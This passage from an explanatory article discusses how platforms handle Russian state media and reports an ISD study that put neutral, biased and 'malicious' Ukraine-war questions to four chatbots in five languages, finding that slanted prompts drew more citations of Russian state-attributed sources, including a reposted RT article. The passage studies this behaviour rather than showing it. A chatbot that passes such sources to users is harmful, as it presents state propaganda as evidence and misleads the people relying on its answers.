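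Facebook already mixes these approaches. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, it predicts both engagement and whether users would call a post "worth your time" in a survey, and it reduces the distribution of posts it considers problematic.

None of these rankings uses information about who controls a source. An operator who wants to demote RT because the Russian government runs it would therefore still need a list, or some other input that identifies state control, however good the new objective was. Unlike a list, a new objective can reduce the advantage of provocative posts in general.

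### Chatbots that cite Russian state media

A list also affects only the system that uses it. Twitter could keep RT out of its own recommendations, but not out of YouTube or search engine results. Chatbots that search the web and summarise what they find have since become another route to the same articles.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for ISD, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine. The questions covered five topics, including peace talks, refugees and military recruitment. For each topic, ISD wrote a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. It put all 15 questions to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, producing 300 responses.

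| Type of question | Example | Responses citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whether Ukraine has trouble recruiting soldiers | 11% |
| Biased | When Ukraine will surrender, given its recruitment problems | 18% |
| Malicious | A request for cases of men forced off the street into the army | 24% |
| All | – | 18% |

"State-attributed" included sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies and covert operations as well as outlets like RT and Sputnik, so the 18% does not measure breaches of the EU ban. Two thirds of the questions were slanted towards Russia, so 11% is the better estimate for someone who asks neutral questions, though it rests on only five questions in five languages. A chatbot may also cite a source without endorsing it.

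Of the chatbots, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and it cited nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes refused to answer slanted questions. Language made little difference. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 responses in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German.

Grok also quoted individual posts on X, including some by RT journalists of the kind Twitter once labelled and filtered. It cited pro-Russian influencers too, whom ISD left out of its count.

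Some wartime measures have no direct equivalent in a chatbot. A label on RT's account does not appear beside a chatbot's paraphrase of RT's website, and a chatbot has no feed in which to move the article down. A provider could instead exclude the site from the chatbot's searches or state beside the citation who controls the site.

It was also unclear what EU law required. The European Commission's 2022 letter covered search engines, and Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the ban broadly, but that case concerned people who had posted RT's videos on a website, not a chatbot that summarises an article and links to it.

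ChatGPT had close to 45 million users in the EU when ISD published its study. Once a service reaches 45 million, the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to designate it as a very large search engine, which must then assess and reduce the risks it creates. That duty could extend beyond blocking certain outlets to material that a list of blocked outlets doesn't cover.

Maristany de las Casas recommended that AI companies build a shared, regularly updated register of state-attributed sources and either block them or label them in answers. This would save each company from starting its own list, but the register would have the same gaps. When asked malicious questions in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A register containing only RT's own web addresses would not have covered the repost,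 which looked more authoritative because it appeared alongside verified sources.
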